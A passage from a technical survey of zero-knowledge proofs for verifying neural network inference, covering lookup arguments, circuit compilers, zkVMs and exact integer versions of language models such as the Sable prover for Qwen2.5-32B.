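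As in Freivalds' check, the prover must make its commitment, here to the counts, before it learns X. If it knew that X would be 24, it could claim to have used the last row 64 times, and the false lookup would pass because 97 + 64·51 is 28 modulo 101. It must also commit to the looked-up pairs before learning β, or it could choose a false pair whose combined value matches a true one.

Haböck estimates that LogUp is more than 3.9 times faster than the Plookup approach when 20 columns share a table. The estimate is based on a theoretical count of operations and assumes an elliptic-curve commitment.

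### Adding the fractions without committing to them

In the simplest version of LogUp, the prover commits to every fraction 1/(X − wᵢ) so that sumcheck can add them up. For a large network, this would make the commitment very large. Sable makes about 1.08 × 10¹¹ lookups for a text of 4,096 tokens, and each fraction would take up four ordinary field elements because X comes from an extension field. The fractions would come to 4.3 × 10¹¹ elements, nearly four times as much as everything Sable commits to now.

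Papini, of the rollup developer StarkWare, and Haböck, of its competitor Polygon, removed these commitments in *Improving logarithmic derivative lookups using GKR* (2023). Their prover stores each fraction's numerator and denominator separately and adds the fractions in pairs, using a/b + c/d = (ad + cb)/(bd). In the ReLU example, 1/2 + 1/25 becomes 27/50, and adding the remaining 1/2 gives 104/100. Modulo 101 that is 3/(−1), or 98, as before. Repeated pairing forms a tree whose layers halve in size. Each layer uses only additions and multiplications in a regular pattern, so GKR can prove the tree from the root down. The prover's only extra commitment is to the column of counts.

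The tree takes about 43 field multiplications per lookup, compared with 19 for the simplest LogUp, but an elliptic-curve commitment takes the equivalent of several hundred multiplications per element. Papini and Haböck expected at least a tenfold saving with such commitments and a two- to tenfold saving with hash-based ones. They based these estimates on operation counts and had not yet tested them.

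Sable uses this tree with one change. Solberg merges the tree's bottom layer with the check of the prover's other equations, so that one sumcheck covers both. The prover can then look up the value of a formula, such as the remainder in a rounding step, without committing to that value separately.

### Tables too large to write down

Lookup tables grow exponentially with the bit width of their inputs, so a table for an operation on two 64-bit numbers would need 2¹²⁸ rows. Machine learning uses narrower numbers, but Benno and colleagues note that EZKL, a toolkit that compiles networks into Halo2 circuits, can still use tables only for small ranges of values.

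*Unlocking the Lookup Singularity with Lasso* (Setty, Thaler and Wahby) describes Lasso, a lookup argument that can avoid writing out such tables. For m lookups into an ordinary table of n rows, the prover commits to only m + n field elements. If a table is decomposable, meaning that its entries can be computed from lookups in much smaller tables, the full table never has to be built. The zkVM Jolt relies on decomposable tables to cover processor instructions.

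ReLU is decomposable. Take a signed 16-bit number x with sign bit b, and split it into an upper and a lower byte. Then

ReLU(x) = (1 − b)·upper·256 + (1 − b)·lower.

For x = 300, the upper byte is 1, the lower byte is 44 and b is 0, so the result is 256 + 44. For a negative x, b is 1 and both terms are zero. Each factor depends on only one byte, so tables of 256 rows can replace a single table of 65,536 rows. For a 64-bit input split into eight bytes, a few thousand rows replace 2⁶⁴.

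Jolt Atlas uses the same technique on networks stored in ONNX, a standard file format, but doesn't use LogUp's fractions. For each lookup, the prover represents the row it reads as a list with a 1 at that row and 0 everywhere else. For the last row of the five-row ReLU table, the list is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Sumchecks then show that every entry is 0 or 1, that the entries add up to 1, and that the list multiplied by the output column (0, 0, 0, 1, 2) gives the claimed result, 2. For a 64-bit input, the prover uses eight short lists, one for each byte. Nearly all their entries are zeros, which add very little work under an elliptic-curve commitment.

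Smooth functions such as tanh, and erf (which appears in GELU), do not split into smaller lookups as neatly as ReLU. Jolt Atlas handles them by dividing every input by 4 before the lookup, which keeps the table within 2¹⁶ entries. The idea comes from TeleSparse, an earlier system that rescales the network's weights to cancel the effect exactly. Benno and colleagues skip the rescaling because it would mean committing to new weights, so Jolt Atlas proves a slightly different network. They argue that most inputs lie where these functions are nearly flat, and report output differences of less than 55 units on a scale of 128, which could still be a sizeable error.

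### Softmax and normalisation

In zkLLM, Sun and colleagues first remove the division from softmax. Dividing exp(s) by a total is the same as computing exp(s − z), where z is the logarithm of that total. The prover computes z for each row of scores, and the proof shows that the row's weights add up to one within a rounding tolerance.

The remaining exponentials have wide inputs, but exp(a + b) = exp(a)·exp(b), so zkLLM splits each input into digits and looks up each digit separately. For example, exp(−3.27) is the product of exp(−3) = 0.0498, exp(−0.2) = 0.8187 and exp(−0.07) = 0.9324, which is 0.0380. Three tables of ten rows replace one table of a thousand rows. The lowest digits barely affect the product, so the prover only has to show that they are in range. zkLLM's lookup argument, tlookup, applies the LogUp identity to whole arrays at once in a form that suits graphics cards. Aztec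 split XOR inputs in a similar way, but it combined the results by placing their bits side by side, whereas zkLLM multiplies them.

Solberg uses one large table instead. For each row of scores, Sable's prover finds the largest score M and looks up the exponential of −(M − s), suitably scaled, for every score s. The table has about 8.4 million entries, one for each non-negative difference M − s it allows, and stores the results as integers from 0 to 1,024. Because it has no entries for negative differences, the lookup also proves that no score exceeds M.

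The prover must still show that some score equals M, since an inflated M would push the weights towards zero and change how they round. Sable does this with a second kind of lookup, whose table is the model's list of keys. The prover names a position, looks up the key there and shows that its product with the query is M.

Division and normalisation have wide inputs too. The sum of the softmax weights in a row can be anything from 2¹⁰ to 2³⁰, and a table with an entry for each value would be too big. Sable writes the sum as a power of two times a 16-bit number, much as floating-point formats do, plus a remainder that it drops. It looks up the reciprocal of the 16-bit number and shifts the result to account for the power of two. Normalisation works the same way with a table of inverse square roots.

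Sable combines all its fixed tables into a single table of 2²⁶ rows, using a tag to distinguish entries for range checks, exponentials and other uses. About half the rows are for range checks of up to 24 bits, and each check takes one lookup whatever its width.

*NanoZK* uses a simpler design, with a table of 65,536 rows for each function. The exponential table, for example, covers inputs from −8 to 8 in steps of 1/4,096. The circuit does the rest with additions and multiplications. It computes the sum of squares for normalisation directly, and it proves a division by multiplying the prover's quotient by the divisor and checking the result against the dividend. The tables' average relative error is 0.026% for GELU and 0.003% for the inverse square root. In a 12-layer test model, the error grew from 5 × 10⁻⁵ with one layer approximated to 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ with all twelve, so it grew more slowly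 than the number of approximated layers.

### More lookups than the prime can count

The LogUp identity holds only for fewer than p lookups, because the counts are numbers modulo p. In the ReLU example, suppose the prover includes the false value 9 101 times. Each copy contributes 1/(X − 9), and 101 times anything is zero modulo 101, so the false lookups add zero to the sum for every X and the verifier accepts.

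Blockchain developers knew about this limit. Haböck's proof assumes the number of lookups stays below it, and Miden's *LogUp*, a documentation page for a blockchain virtual machine, also requires the number of lookups to be smaller than the size of the field. Provers that use elliptic curves, including zkLLM, cannot reach the limit because they work modulo primes of around 255 bits. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and its 1.08 × 10¹¹ lookups for 4,096 tokens are about fifty times that number. A cheating prover would need more than two billion identical false lookups, but the proof contains enough lookups to include them.

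Solberg's remedy is to split the lookups into chunks of at most 2³⁰, about half of p, and keep a separate column of counts for each, so that no value can occur p times within a chunk. The 4,096-token proof has 103 chunks, slightly more than the minimum, because Sable never divides the lookups of one proof component between chunks. A single GKR proof over the table covers all the chunks by combining their counts with random weights. The main overhead is the extra columns, which hold 6.9 × 10⁹ counts, equivalent to about 6% of the values committed for that proof.

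Longer texts make the problem worse, because every attention score needs a softmax lookup and a text of S tokens has S(S + 1)/2 scores per attention head. Sable divides the grid of query-key pairs into 128 × 128 tiles and skips those in which every key comes later than every query. For 4,096 tokens, this leaves 8.65 million entries per head. Qwen2.5-32B has 40 heads in each of its 64 layers, so it needs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ softmax lookups.

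| | One text of 4,096 tokens | Four texts of 4,096 tokens | One text of 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lookups | 1.08 × 10¹¹ | 4.31 × 10¹¹ | 7.20 × 10¹¹ |
| Softmax lookups (calculated from the tiles) | 0.22 × 10¹¹ | 0.89 × 10¹¹ | 3.46 × 10¹¹ |
| Softmax share | 21% | 21% | 48% |
| Chunks | 103 | 416 | 726 |

The last two columns cover the same number of tokens, but the single long text needs 67% more lookups. Making a text four times as long multiplies its softmax lookups by almost 16 and its other lookups by a little over 4. Better lookup arguments can reduce the work needed for each lookup, but not the number of scores, which is a property of the model.

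### How much neural network provers use unchanged

Lookup arguments have carried over from blockchain work with very few changes to their mathematics. NanoZK uses Halo2's built-in lookup argument, a close relative of Plookup, unchanged. zkLLM and Sable use the LogUp identity exactly as Haböck stated it, and Sable adds the fraction tree of Papini and Haböck. Jolt Atlas keeps Jolt's method of reading decomposable tables. Even Sable's lookups into the model's own keys have a blockchain counterpart. In StarkWare's prover S-two, components exchange values through LogUp, and each value that one component uses must match a value that another supplies.

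The new work was mostly on the tables and the steps around them. Blockchain programs need exact operations on bits and machine words, so each operation determines its table. For a neural network, designers have to choose a range and a precision for each function and find a way to split softmax into pieces. Chunking is also new work, although it follows from a condition in the original theorem.

Neural network developers benefit less from the checking that blockchain companies have paid for. In *Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, Avigad, Ganor and colleagues (2026) used the proof assistant Lean to verify the LogUp protocol for S-two, whose prime, 2³¹ − 1, is close in size to Sable's. They proved that a false lookup can pass only if the random challenge falls in a small set of bad values. But they did not model the code that gathers the lookups from all the components, and Sable does its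 chunking at that step.

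## Circuit compilers and zero-knowledge virtual machines

Sumcheck and lookup arguments each prove one kind of step. A developer with a trained model file also needs a way to turn the whole file into a provable statement, and blockchain projects had built two general tools for this. A circuit compiler translates a computation into a fixed set of equations. A zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM) runs the computation as an ordinary program and proves that the processor followed the program's instructions. Either tool can in principle handle any neural network, but in practice circuit compilers run out of memory, and zkVMs do most of their work on instructions other than multiplications.

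### Laying out a network on a grid

Halo2 and Kimchi (the Mina blockchain's proof system) descend from Plonk, which Ariel Gabizon and colleagues published in 2019. In a Plonk-style circuit, the prover writes the witness into a grid. The two rows below hold the one-neuron network from earlier, which has weights 3 and −2, inputs 5 and 4, and a ReLU.

| Row | Active rule | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
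|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dot product | 5 | 4 | 3 | −2 | 7 |
| 2 | ReLU | 7 | 7 | | | |

*ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of rule. A gate is a polynomial equation on the cells of one row or neighbouring rows. Here, it requires column 5 to equal column 1 times column 3 plus column 2 times column 4. A lookup constraint requires the pair (7, 7) in row 2 to appear in the ReLU table. A copy constraint requires the 7 at the end of row 1 to equal the 7 at the start of row 2, since otherwise the prover could apply ReLU to some other number. Extra columns of zeros and ones, called selectors, switch each rule on in the right rows.

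The same computation can fill the grid in many ways. With 41 columns, one row has room for 20 products and their sum, so a dot product of length 768 takes 39 rows, plus one row with a different gate to add up the 39 partial sums. Each row can instead add its products to a running total from the row before. That leaves room for only 19 products per row, so the dot product takes 41 rows, but it needs no second gate.

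Such choices matter because Halo2's prover treats each column as a polynomial, runs Fourier transforms on it and commits to it. Proving time therefore grows roughly with the number of rows times the number of columns. The number of rows must be a power of two, so a circuit that needs 2²⁰ + 1 rows has to use 2²¹.

Chen and colleagues describe a circuit with 10 columns and 2²⁰ rows, 100 of them free, that needs one more 16-bit ReLU. A lookup table would take one row but add three columns, each with more than a million cells. Splitting the input into bits with the existing gates takes 32 rows, which fit in the free space, so this method is faster even though it uses more rows. For 2¹⁸ ReLUs, bit-splitting would take 2²³ rows, and the table would probably be faster.

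The ZKML compiler searches for a good circuit layout. It lists possible gates for each type of layer, including Freivalds' check for matrix products, and simulates the circuit's grid at different widths. It then estimates each layout's proving time from a one-time benchmark of the machine. The search improved performance by up to 131% over a fixed layout.

### How far the compilers scale

Modulus Labs, a company working on zkML, ran an early test of existing proof systems on neural networks. *The Cost of Intelligence* (Cao, Cosby and colleagues, 2023) compared the proving time and memory use of six systems on multilayer perceptrons, simple networks made of matrix products and activation functions. Five were general-purpose systems (Groth16, Gemini, Winterfell, Halo2 and Plonky2), and the sixth was zkCNN. The paper appeared on 31 January 2023, although a cryptography archive lists it under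 2026. It concluded by arguing for a custom prover.

Developers got much further with Halo2. EZKL, a toolkit built on it, handles models from random forests to small transformers. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) found in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* that EZKL's proving time and memory use grow in proportion to the number of constraints. Proving took 3.1 seconds for a small image network with about 20,000 parameters and 2,781 seconds for nanoGPT, a toy language model with 250,000 parameters.

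Memory was the tighter limit. EZKL's prover needs a proving key, a file that describes the circuit in preprocessed form, and for nanoGPT this key took up 219 GB. At the same ratio of key size to arithmetic, proving a single token of GPT-2 would require a key of roughly a terabyte. The verifier needed only a 4.2 kB key and took 2.7 seconds to check the proof. South and colleagues also needed a separate proof for every generated token. They suggest returning the model's answer immediately and proving it later, or only when someone challenges it.

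ZKML reached a similar limit with a larger model. The largest network it could prove with less than 1 TB of memory was a distilled GPT-2 with 81 million parameters, and the proof took 3,652 seconds. It covered 189 million arithmetic operations, about as many as one token requires. An image-generating model with a quarter of the parameters but 120 times as many operations took almost the same time, so the number of operations alone does not reliably predict proving time.

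ZKML took both its proof system, Halo2, and its setup parameters from blockchains. Halo2's most compact commitments require a trusted setup, in which participants jointly generate public parameters and destroy the secrets used to create them. Chen and colleagues used parameters that more than 75 people had already generated for other Halo2 projects. Those parameters support at most 2²⁸ rows, so ZKML has the same limit.

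### Proving a large model in pieces

Proving a model piece by piece and merging the proofs by recursion can get around the memory limit. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (Wang, 2025) does this for parts of DeepSeek-V3, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Its system, ZK-DeepSeek, cuts each matrix into segments, proves each segment with Kimchi and merges the proofs in pairs until one is left. It merges them with Pickles, Mina's recursion system, which alternates between two elliptic curves, each suited to checking proofs made on the other. Every proof is 32 to 36 kB and takes about a third of a second to check, however much computation it covers.

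Proving is very slow, however. For 24 tokens, proving the product with one 7,168×512 weight matrix took 204,138 seconds, or more than two days, on a desktop computer with 64 GB of memory. Proving one softmax step took 39,456 seconds, about half a second per score. Wang timed individual components and did not prove a complete pass through the model. The prover ran on a CPU, and Wang expects a GPU version to be faster by several orders of magnitude.

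About 95% of the time for the matrix product went into proofs about the weights, which Wang proposes to reuse for later requests. Reusing them looks unsafe because Wang combines the entries of each matrix using powers of a random number z, and the weight proofs depend on z. A prover that reuses the proofs knows z before it computes the next output, so it can search for a wrong output that satisfies the equation at that z. Freivalds' check fails in the same way if the prover learns v too early. A sound version would apparently need a fresh z, and therefore new weight proofs, for each request.

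### Proving a processor's run

Developers can avoid designing circuits by using a zkVM. They write a program in an ordinary language such as Rust and compile it, usually for RISC-V, an open instruction set. The zkVM runs the program and records a row for every instruction, containing the instruction's position in the program and the values it read and wrote. The loop below computes a dot product, with values from the first pass of the one-neuron example.

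| Step | Instruction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load a weight from memory | r1 = 3 |
| 2 | Load an input from memory | r2 = 5 |
| 3 | Multiply | r3 = 15 |
| 4 | Add to the running total | r4 = 0 + 15 = 15 |
| 5 | Move to the next weight | new address |
| 6 | Move to the next input | new address |
| 7 | Return to step 1 if any weights are left | jump |

The proof must establish four facts about every row. The instruction must be the one the committed program contains at that position. Its result must be correct, which Jolt proves with lookups and many other zkVMs prove with a set of constraints for each type of instruction. The next row must continue at the correct position, which after step 7 depends on whether the jump happened. Any value read from a register or memory must be the last one written there.

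Proving this last fact is called memory checking. Jolt's method records how much each write changes a value. In the first pass, step 4 changes r4 from 0 to 15, an increase of 15. In the second pass, the product is −2·4 = −8 and r4 drops to 7, a change of −8. Anything that reads r4 afterwards must get the sum of the earlier changes, 15 − 8 = 7. In general, the value at address a just before step j is

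Val(a, j) = Σ_{i<j} W(a, i)·Inc(i),

where Inc(i) is the change made at step i, and W(a, i) is 1 if that step writes to a and 0 if it does not. This is a sum of products, so the prover can use sumcheck.

A long program produces billions of rows. The zkVM cuts them into pieces, proves the pieces in parallel and merges the proofs by recursion.

### Ethereum blocks in real time

Most of the demand for fast zkVMs has come from Ethereum. In July 2025 the Ethereum Foundation defined real-time proving as proving at least 99% of blocks within 10 seconds, since spreading data across the network takes about 1.5 of the 12 seconds between blocks. It also required proofs to be under 300 KiB and to have at least 100 bits of security at first, with 128 bits as the long-term target.

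Two months earlier, Succinct's zkVM SP1 Hypercube had nearly matched that speed. It proved 93% of a sample of 10,000 blocks in under 12 seconds, but needed 200 RTX 4090 graphics cards, according to The Block's *Succinct introduces zkVM ‘SP1 Hypercube,’ claims real-time Ethereum proving*. A later version proved 99.7% of blocks in that time on 16 newer cards (Succinct's *SP1 Hypercube Achieves Real Time Proving with 16 GPUs*).

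The hardware requirement kept falling in 2026. In April, OpenVM, a zkVM from the company Axiom, proved 99% of blocks within 7.9 seconds on 16 cards, at an average cost of one cent per block (Sun of Axiom (2026), *Faster Real-Time Proving with OpenVM 2.0 Beta*). By July, a preview version needed only four cards to prove 99% of blocks within 9.7 seconds (Sun (2026), *Proving Ethereum in Real Time on 4 GPUs*). In October, the rollup developer ZKsync announced that its prover, Airbender Prime, had proved 7,200 consecutive blocks on a single card, 99% of them within 10 seconds (EconoTimes (2026), *Celestia Posts 3.07 Tb/s Fibre Result as ZKsync Tests Ethereum Proving*).

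Part of this progress comes from faster cards, and some of the rest doesn't help zkML. Axiom's Sun attributes most of the July improvement to running the RISC-V program faster on the host computer, which doesn't help a prover that has no RISC-V program to run.

### What one GPT-2 token would take

Published speeds allow a rough estimate of how fast a zkVM could prove a language model's computation. GPT-2 needs about 124 million multiply-adds per token, 85 million in its 12 blocks and 39 million to score the vocabulary at the end. The loop above uses seven instructions for each multiply-add. Unrolling it, which means writing out many passes in a row so that the program rarely has to jump or update addresses, reduces this to about four. One token therefore takes between 0.5 billion instructions with unrolling and 0.9 billion without, not counting attention scores, softmax, normalisation or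 rounding.

When ZKsync launched the first Airbender in 2025, it reported speeds on one H100 graphics card of 21.8 million instructions per second for the initial proofs and 8.5 million for the whole process. At 8.5 million per second, proving one GPT-2 token would take 58 to 102 seconds. Newer versions should be faster, since the first Airbender averaged just under 35 seconds per Ethereum block on one card and Airbender Prime takes less than 10 for nearly all blocks. *Proving Ethereum in Real Time with OpenVM 2.0* (Sun, 2026) reports that OpenVM 2.0 ran a standard processor benchmark at 139 million instructions per second on 16 cards. At that speed, proving a GPT-2 token could take about 4 to 6 seconds.

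These times compare well with the hour ZKML needed for about the same amount of arithmetic, though on very different hardware. Specialised provers are faster. zkGPT proved a GPT-2 inference in 21.8 seconds on 32 processor threads, and Qu and colleagues measured it at 185 times the speed of ZKML. zkVMs fall further behind as the text gets longer, because they have to execute every multiply-add for each token, while a sumcheck prover handles all the tokens in one pass over each weight matrix. The first Airbender would take 31 to 54 minutes for 32 tokens.

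Provers for specific kinds of model have since become much faster. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve proves 110 tokens per second on one H100 for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters. Maverick uses about 17 billion of those parameters for any one token, so FlashProve proves about 2 × 10¹² multiply-adds per second, roughly a million times as many as the first Airbender would on the same type of card.

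### Precompiles

Blockchain programs have a milder version of this problem. Some operations, such as hash functions and signature checks, run quickly on an ordinary processor but take a lot of computation to prove one instruction at a time. *The Hunt*, a post on Ethereum's research forum, describes a search for real transactions that overload provers for this reason. zkVM developers therefore add precompiles, which are special circuits for frequent operations. The main program records a single call to the precompile, a separate table proves the operation, and a lookup argument checks that the inputs and outputs in the call match those in the table. OpenVM customers can have such circuits added as extensions for their own programs.

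A precompile for matrix products could use sumcheck in the same way, but the weights would still be in the zkVM's memory. If proving one weight read takes as much work as proving one instruction, the first Airbender would need about 15 seconds per token to prove 124 million reads, only a four- to sevenfold reduction. Packing several small weights into each memory word would help. To save much more, the developer has to keep the matrices outside the processor's memory and use commitments to connect one product to the next.

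Softmax, normalisation and activation functions also work on whole arrays, so they need their own precompiles. Once these are added, the RISC-V program does little more than call the precompiles in the fixed order that the ONNX file already specifies. The developer has in effect built a specialised neural network prover that makes little use of the RISC-V processor.

### From Jolt to Jolt Atlas

Benno and colleagues at ICME Labs replaced Jolt's RISC-V instructions with ONNX operations such as matrix products, ReLU and softmax. These operations run in a fixed order, so general-purpose registers and memory are unnecessary.

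The structure of the proof changed much less. A Jolt proof is a network of sumchecks in which the claim left over from one check becomes the starting point of another, and Benno and colleagues kept this arrangement almost unchanged. They also kept Jolt's techniques of defining many witness columns as formulas over other columns, so that the prover doesn't have to commit to the derived columns, and of processing large tables in several passes to save memory.

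Jolt Atlas replaces Jolt's commitment scheme, Dory, with HyperKZG. Benno and colleagues consider Dory worthwhile only for witnesses of more than 2²⁶ elements, and Jolt Atlas commits to less data. HyperKZG has short openings but requires a trusted setup.

The conversion happened in stages. One design that Benno and colleagues describe still breaks each array operation into single-number steps and checks a program counter, much like a zkVM, while a newer design checks whole arrays at once.

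On a MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory, Jolt Atlas proved nanoGPT in 14 seconds and checked the proof in half a second. EZKL's published time for the same model is 237 seconds, plus 404 seconds to generate keys. Inference Labs lists a 28-core cloud machine with 448 GB of memory for EZKL's nanoGPT work, so Jolt Atlas was faster despite using a much smaller machine. However, Jolt Atlas's compressed activation tables make its version of a network less exact.

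Proving GPT-2 took about 38 seconds on the same laptop: 16 for sumchecks, 7.5 to run the model and record the witness, and most of the rest for commitments and openings. GPT-2 has 500 times as many parameters as nanoGPT but took less than three times as long, so the two tests probably differed in text length or software version. Even so, the laptop handled a larger model than the one for which ZKML needed nearly a terabyte of memory.

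DeepProve is another zkML system that grew out of a zkVM, Ceno. Benno and colleagues, who are competitors, criticise DeepProve for using the general GKR protocol even for matrix products, where a dedicated sumcheck has less overhead.

### The small steps around a model

zkVMs still have two practical advantages over specialised provers. The first is ease of programming. ZKML and EZKL need a correct circuit for every operation, and Chen and colleagues list errors in translating a model into a circuit as a major concern. With a zkVM, the developer writes ordinary code and can test it with ordinary tools. The second is that all programs share one prover, so an audit of that prover benefits every user. Axiom scheduled internal and external audits before the production release of OpenVM 2.0, which came out in July 2026. A developer who adds a new precompile gives up part of this benefit, because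 the new circuit needs an audit too.

These advantages matter most for the code around a model, which involves little arithmetic but many decisions that depend on the data. One example is splitting text into tokens. ZKML does not support branches or variable-length loops, and South and colleagues left this step out of their proofs by feeding the model pre-split text. Another example is choosing the next token, where finding the highest of GPT-2's 50,257 scores takes about 250,000 instructions, or 0.03 seconds at the first Airbender's speed. Signature checks, for instance on a user's request, can use precompiles already built for blockchains.

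Some evaluations of language models also require running other programs. South and colleagues tested nanoGPT on part of HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. They point out that a provider who wants to keep the generated code secret must also prove that the code ran correctly. A zkVM is designed to run arbitrary programs and produce such proofs.

A zkVM can also combine proofs, because a verifier is a program. A specialised prover could handle the model, and a zkVM could check that proof together with the steps before and after it. The size of the model's proof then matters. Sable's smallest proofs take up 106 MiB, or 28 million 32-bit words, and loading them alone would take the first Airbender more than three seconds. Verifying a short proof takes far less computation, and Halo2 is also used here. Axiom's Sun describes a Halo2-based wrapper that OpenVM applies to its finished proofs.

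## Floating-point arithmetic: exact integer models and tolerance checks

Language models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a few significant digits and a power of two. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 (BF16) keeps eight significant bits. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so 256 + 1 is halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard tie rule rounds it to 256. Adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two ones first gives 256 + 2 = 258, so the result depends on the order of the additions.

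A proof system needs a computation with exactly one correct result. Developers can meet this requirement by replacing the network with an exact integer version and proving that version's computation. Alternatively, they can keep the floating-point network and prove that random samples of its work are correct within a rounding tolerance.

### Why the same model gives different answers

Graphics cards usually keep running totals in a 32-bit format, which reduces rounding differences but does not remove them. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of thousands of terms, which the card adds in groups before combining the partial sums. The grouping affects the rounding, and it depends on the kernel, the routine that computes the product. The software chooses a kernel based on the shapes of the matrices, which depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. The rounding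 in one customer's result can therefore change with the number of other requests in the batch.

Most of these differences are tiny, but if two tokens have nearly equal scores, a rounding difference can swap their order, and the model then continues with a different text. Yuan (2025) found that the batch size and the number and version of graphics cards can all change a model's answers significantly. In reasoning models, small differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

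Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran unmodified inference software on several Nvidia cards. The results matched bit for bit whenever the card type, software versions, number format, division of work among cards and batch size stayed the same. The text of the other requests in a batch had no effect. Results varied randomly only with certain kernels for integer-quantised weights, which add partial sums in whatever order they arrive.

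Cankaya also wrote an emulator that reproduces, bit for bit, the cards' results for the model Qwen3 4B on an ordinary processor. An auditor who has the weights and knows the settings could therefore recompute a reply and expect an exact match. The server would only have to record the batch size for each pass through the model, since the other settings rarely change.

### What exact floating point would cost

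A zero-knowledge proof could in principle follow the fully specified steps of floating-point arithmetic, but this would take a lot of computation. To add two floating-point numbers, a processor shifts the smaller one to line up the digits, adds, finds the new leading digit, shifts again and rounds. Addition in a finite field includes none of these extra steps, so the prover would have to prove each shift and rounding separately.

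Sable's integer rounding, which takes one committed value and two lookups per number, gives a rough lower estimate of the work needed to prove floating-point rounding. Running 4,096 tokens through Qwen2.5-32B takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ multiply-adds in the linear layers. If each were rounded once, the proof would need about 2.5 × 10¹⁴ lookups, more than 2,000 times as many as Sable makes. The matrix units of Nvidia's A100 graphics card add eight products at a time, but they first cut each product to a fixed window of 26 bits, so the proof would still have to check a cut for every product. The sumcheck method for matrix products would also no longer apply, because it relies on the result being a plain sum.

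Exponentials are also difficult because Nvidia's cards compute them with built-in tables whose results can differ slightly from correct rounding. Cankaya reproduced one such instruction by storing its output for all 2³² possible inputs, which takes 4 GB. A lookup table with one row per input would have 64 times as many rows as Sable's entire table.

Kernels that always add in the same order make results repeatable, but the slowdown varies. According to Cankaya, batch-independent kernels from the company Thinking Machines Lab reduce throughput by about 20%, while the AI company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its own. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that the reproducible operations in Verde, a system that settles disputes between servers by comparing their computations, slow 32-bit inference on one card by 58% to 98%. Such kernels help anyone who wants to rerun a computation, but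 they don't make it much easier to prove, because the proof must still account for every rounding step.

### Replacing the network with integers

Integer addition involves no rounding, so the order of the additions does not affect the sum. An integer model uses only exact integer operations and rounds at a few defined points, so it gives the same result with every kernel and batch size.

In Sable, layers pass 24-bit integers to each other. Before a matrix product, the model reduces each row to 8-bit integers by dividing all its values by the same power of two and rounding. Suppose a row is (298, −1000, 50). Dividing by 4 would leave −250, outside the allowed range of −127 to 127. Dividing by 8 and rounding gives (37, −125, 6), which represents (296, −1000, 48).

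The prover must also show that 8 was the smallest power of two that worked, by pointing to an entry, here −1000, that would not fit with a scale of 4. Without this check, the prover could choose a coarser scale and change the result while still following the rounding rule.

Weights are 8-bit integers too, with one power-of-two scale for each column of the weight matrix. All the products in a sum have the same scale, so the card adds integers and the model applies the scale once at the end, as a shift followed by rounding.

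One very large activation would force a coarse scale on its whole row. To prevent this, Solberg uses a technique from QuaRot, a method for compressing language models. The conversion program multiplies the activations by a random rotation matrix and adjusts the weights to compensate. This spreads large values over many entries without changing the function the original network computes.

Different computers could round an entry in Sable's lookup tables differently, so the program uses 60-digit arithmetic to recompute every entry close to a rounding boundary. The random choice of a token is also exact, and depends on integer probabilities and a seed. The seed includes a random number from the client so that the server can't choose favourable randomness.

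### Keeping every sum below the prime

The integers must also be small enough for the finite field. A product of two 8-bit values is at most 127 × 127 = 16,129, just under 2¹⁴, so a sum of 2¹⁵ such products stays below 2²⁹. Sable's prime is about 2³¹, which leaves room for both positive and negative sums. With 16-bit inputs, the sum of only two products could exceed the prime.

Attention needs similar limits. Rotating the queries and keys to encode their positions can increase an 8-bit value to 180. The softmax weights go up to 1,024, and a long text has many of them, so Sable adds the weighted values in blocks of 4,096 tokens and rounds each block's sum before combining the sums.

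| Sum in Sable | Number of terms | Largest term | Bound on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | Up to 2¹⁵ | 127 × 127 | 2²⁹ |
| Attention score | 128 | 180 × 180 | 2²² |
| Weighted values in one block | 2¹² | 1,024 × 127 | 2²⁹ |
| Last product in a mixture-of-experts layer | 6,144 | 127 × 1,023 | 2²⁹·⁶ |

The equations that prove rounding and rescaling also need bounds. Normalisation, for example, divides a row by the square root of its sum of squares. Sable looks up that root in a table for numbers between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶, so it first multiplies a small sum by a power of two to bring it into this range. If the true sum is 130,050, multiplying it by 2¹⁴ gives 2,130,739,200, which is p + 32,767. In the field, that equals 32,767, which lies in the table's range. A cheating prover could then claim that the sum was about 2 and make the whole row about 255 times too large.

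Sable rules this out with one more lookup, which allows such a multiplication only for sums below 2¹⁶. The largest possible result is then 2³⁰, so it cannot wrap around. These multiplications are not rare in practice, since 1.7% of the rows in two of the model's matrix products need to be scaled up this way on ordinary text. Solberg found a similar gap in another rescaling step during development, when a randomised search produced false values that passed the checks.

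Solberg proves that, with all the bounds in place, each step has exactly one output that satisfies its equations, so a witness that passes every check must match the model's true run.

The integer model still has no defined result if a value leaves its permitted range, and an honest prover then has to stop. No value left its range when Qwen2.5-32B was tested on 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and 160 adversarial sequences, but someone who knows the weights could search for an input that pushes one out.

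### How much accuracy the integer model loses

Solberg compared Sable's integer models with the original BF16 models and two common 8-bit versions. FP8 uses 8-bit floating-point numbers, and SmoothQuant INT8 uses 8-bit integers for matrix products but keeps other steps in floating point. The perplexity and greedy-token tests used WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. The greedy token is the one with the highest score. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

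| Model | Version | Perplexity | Same greedy token as BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | BF16 | 5.151 | | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| | FP8 | +0.7% | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| | SmoothQuant INT8 | +1.6% | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| | Sable | +8.3% | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | BF16 | 7.444 | | 81.8% | 93.9% |
| | FP8 | +0.5% | 94.8% | 81.9% | 94.3% |
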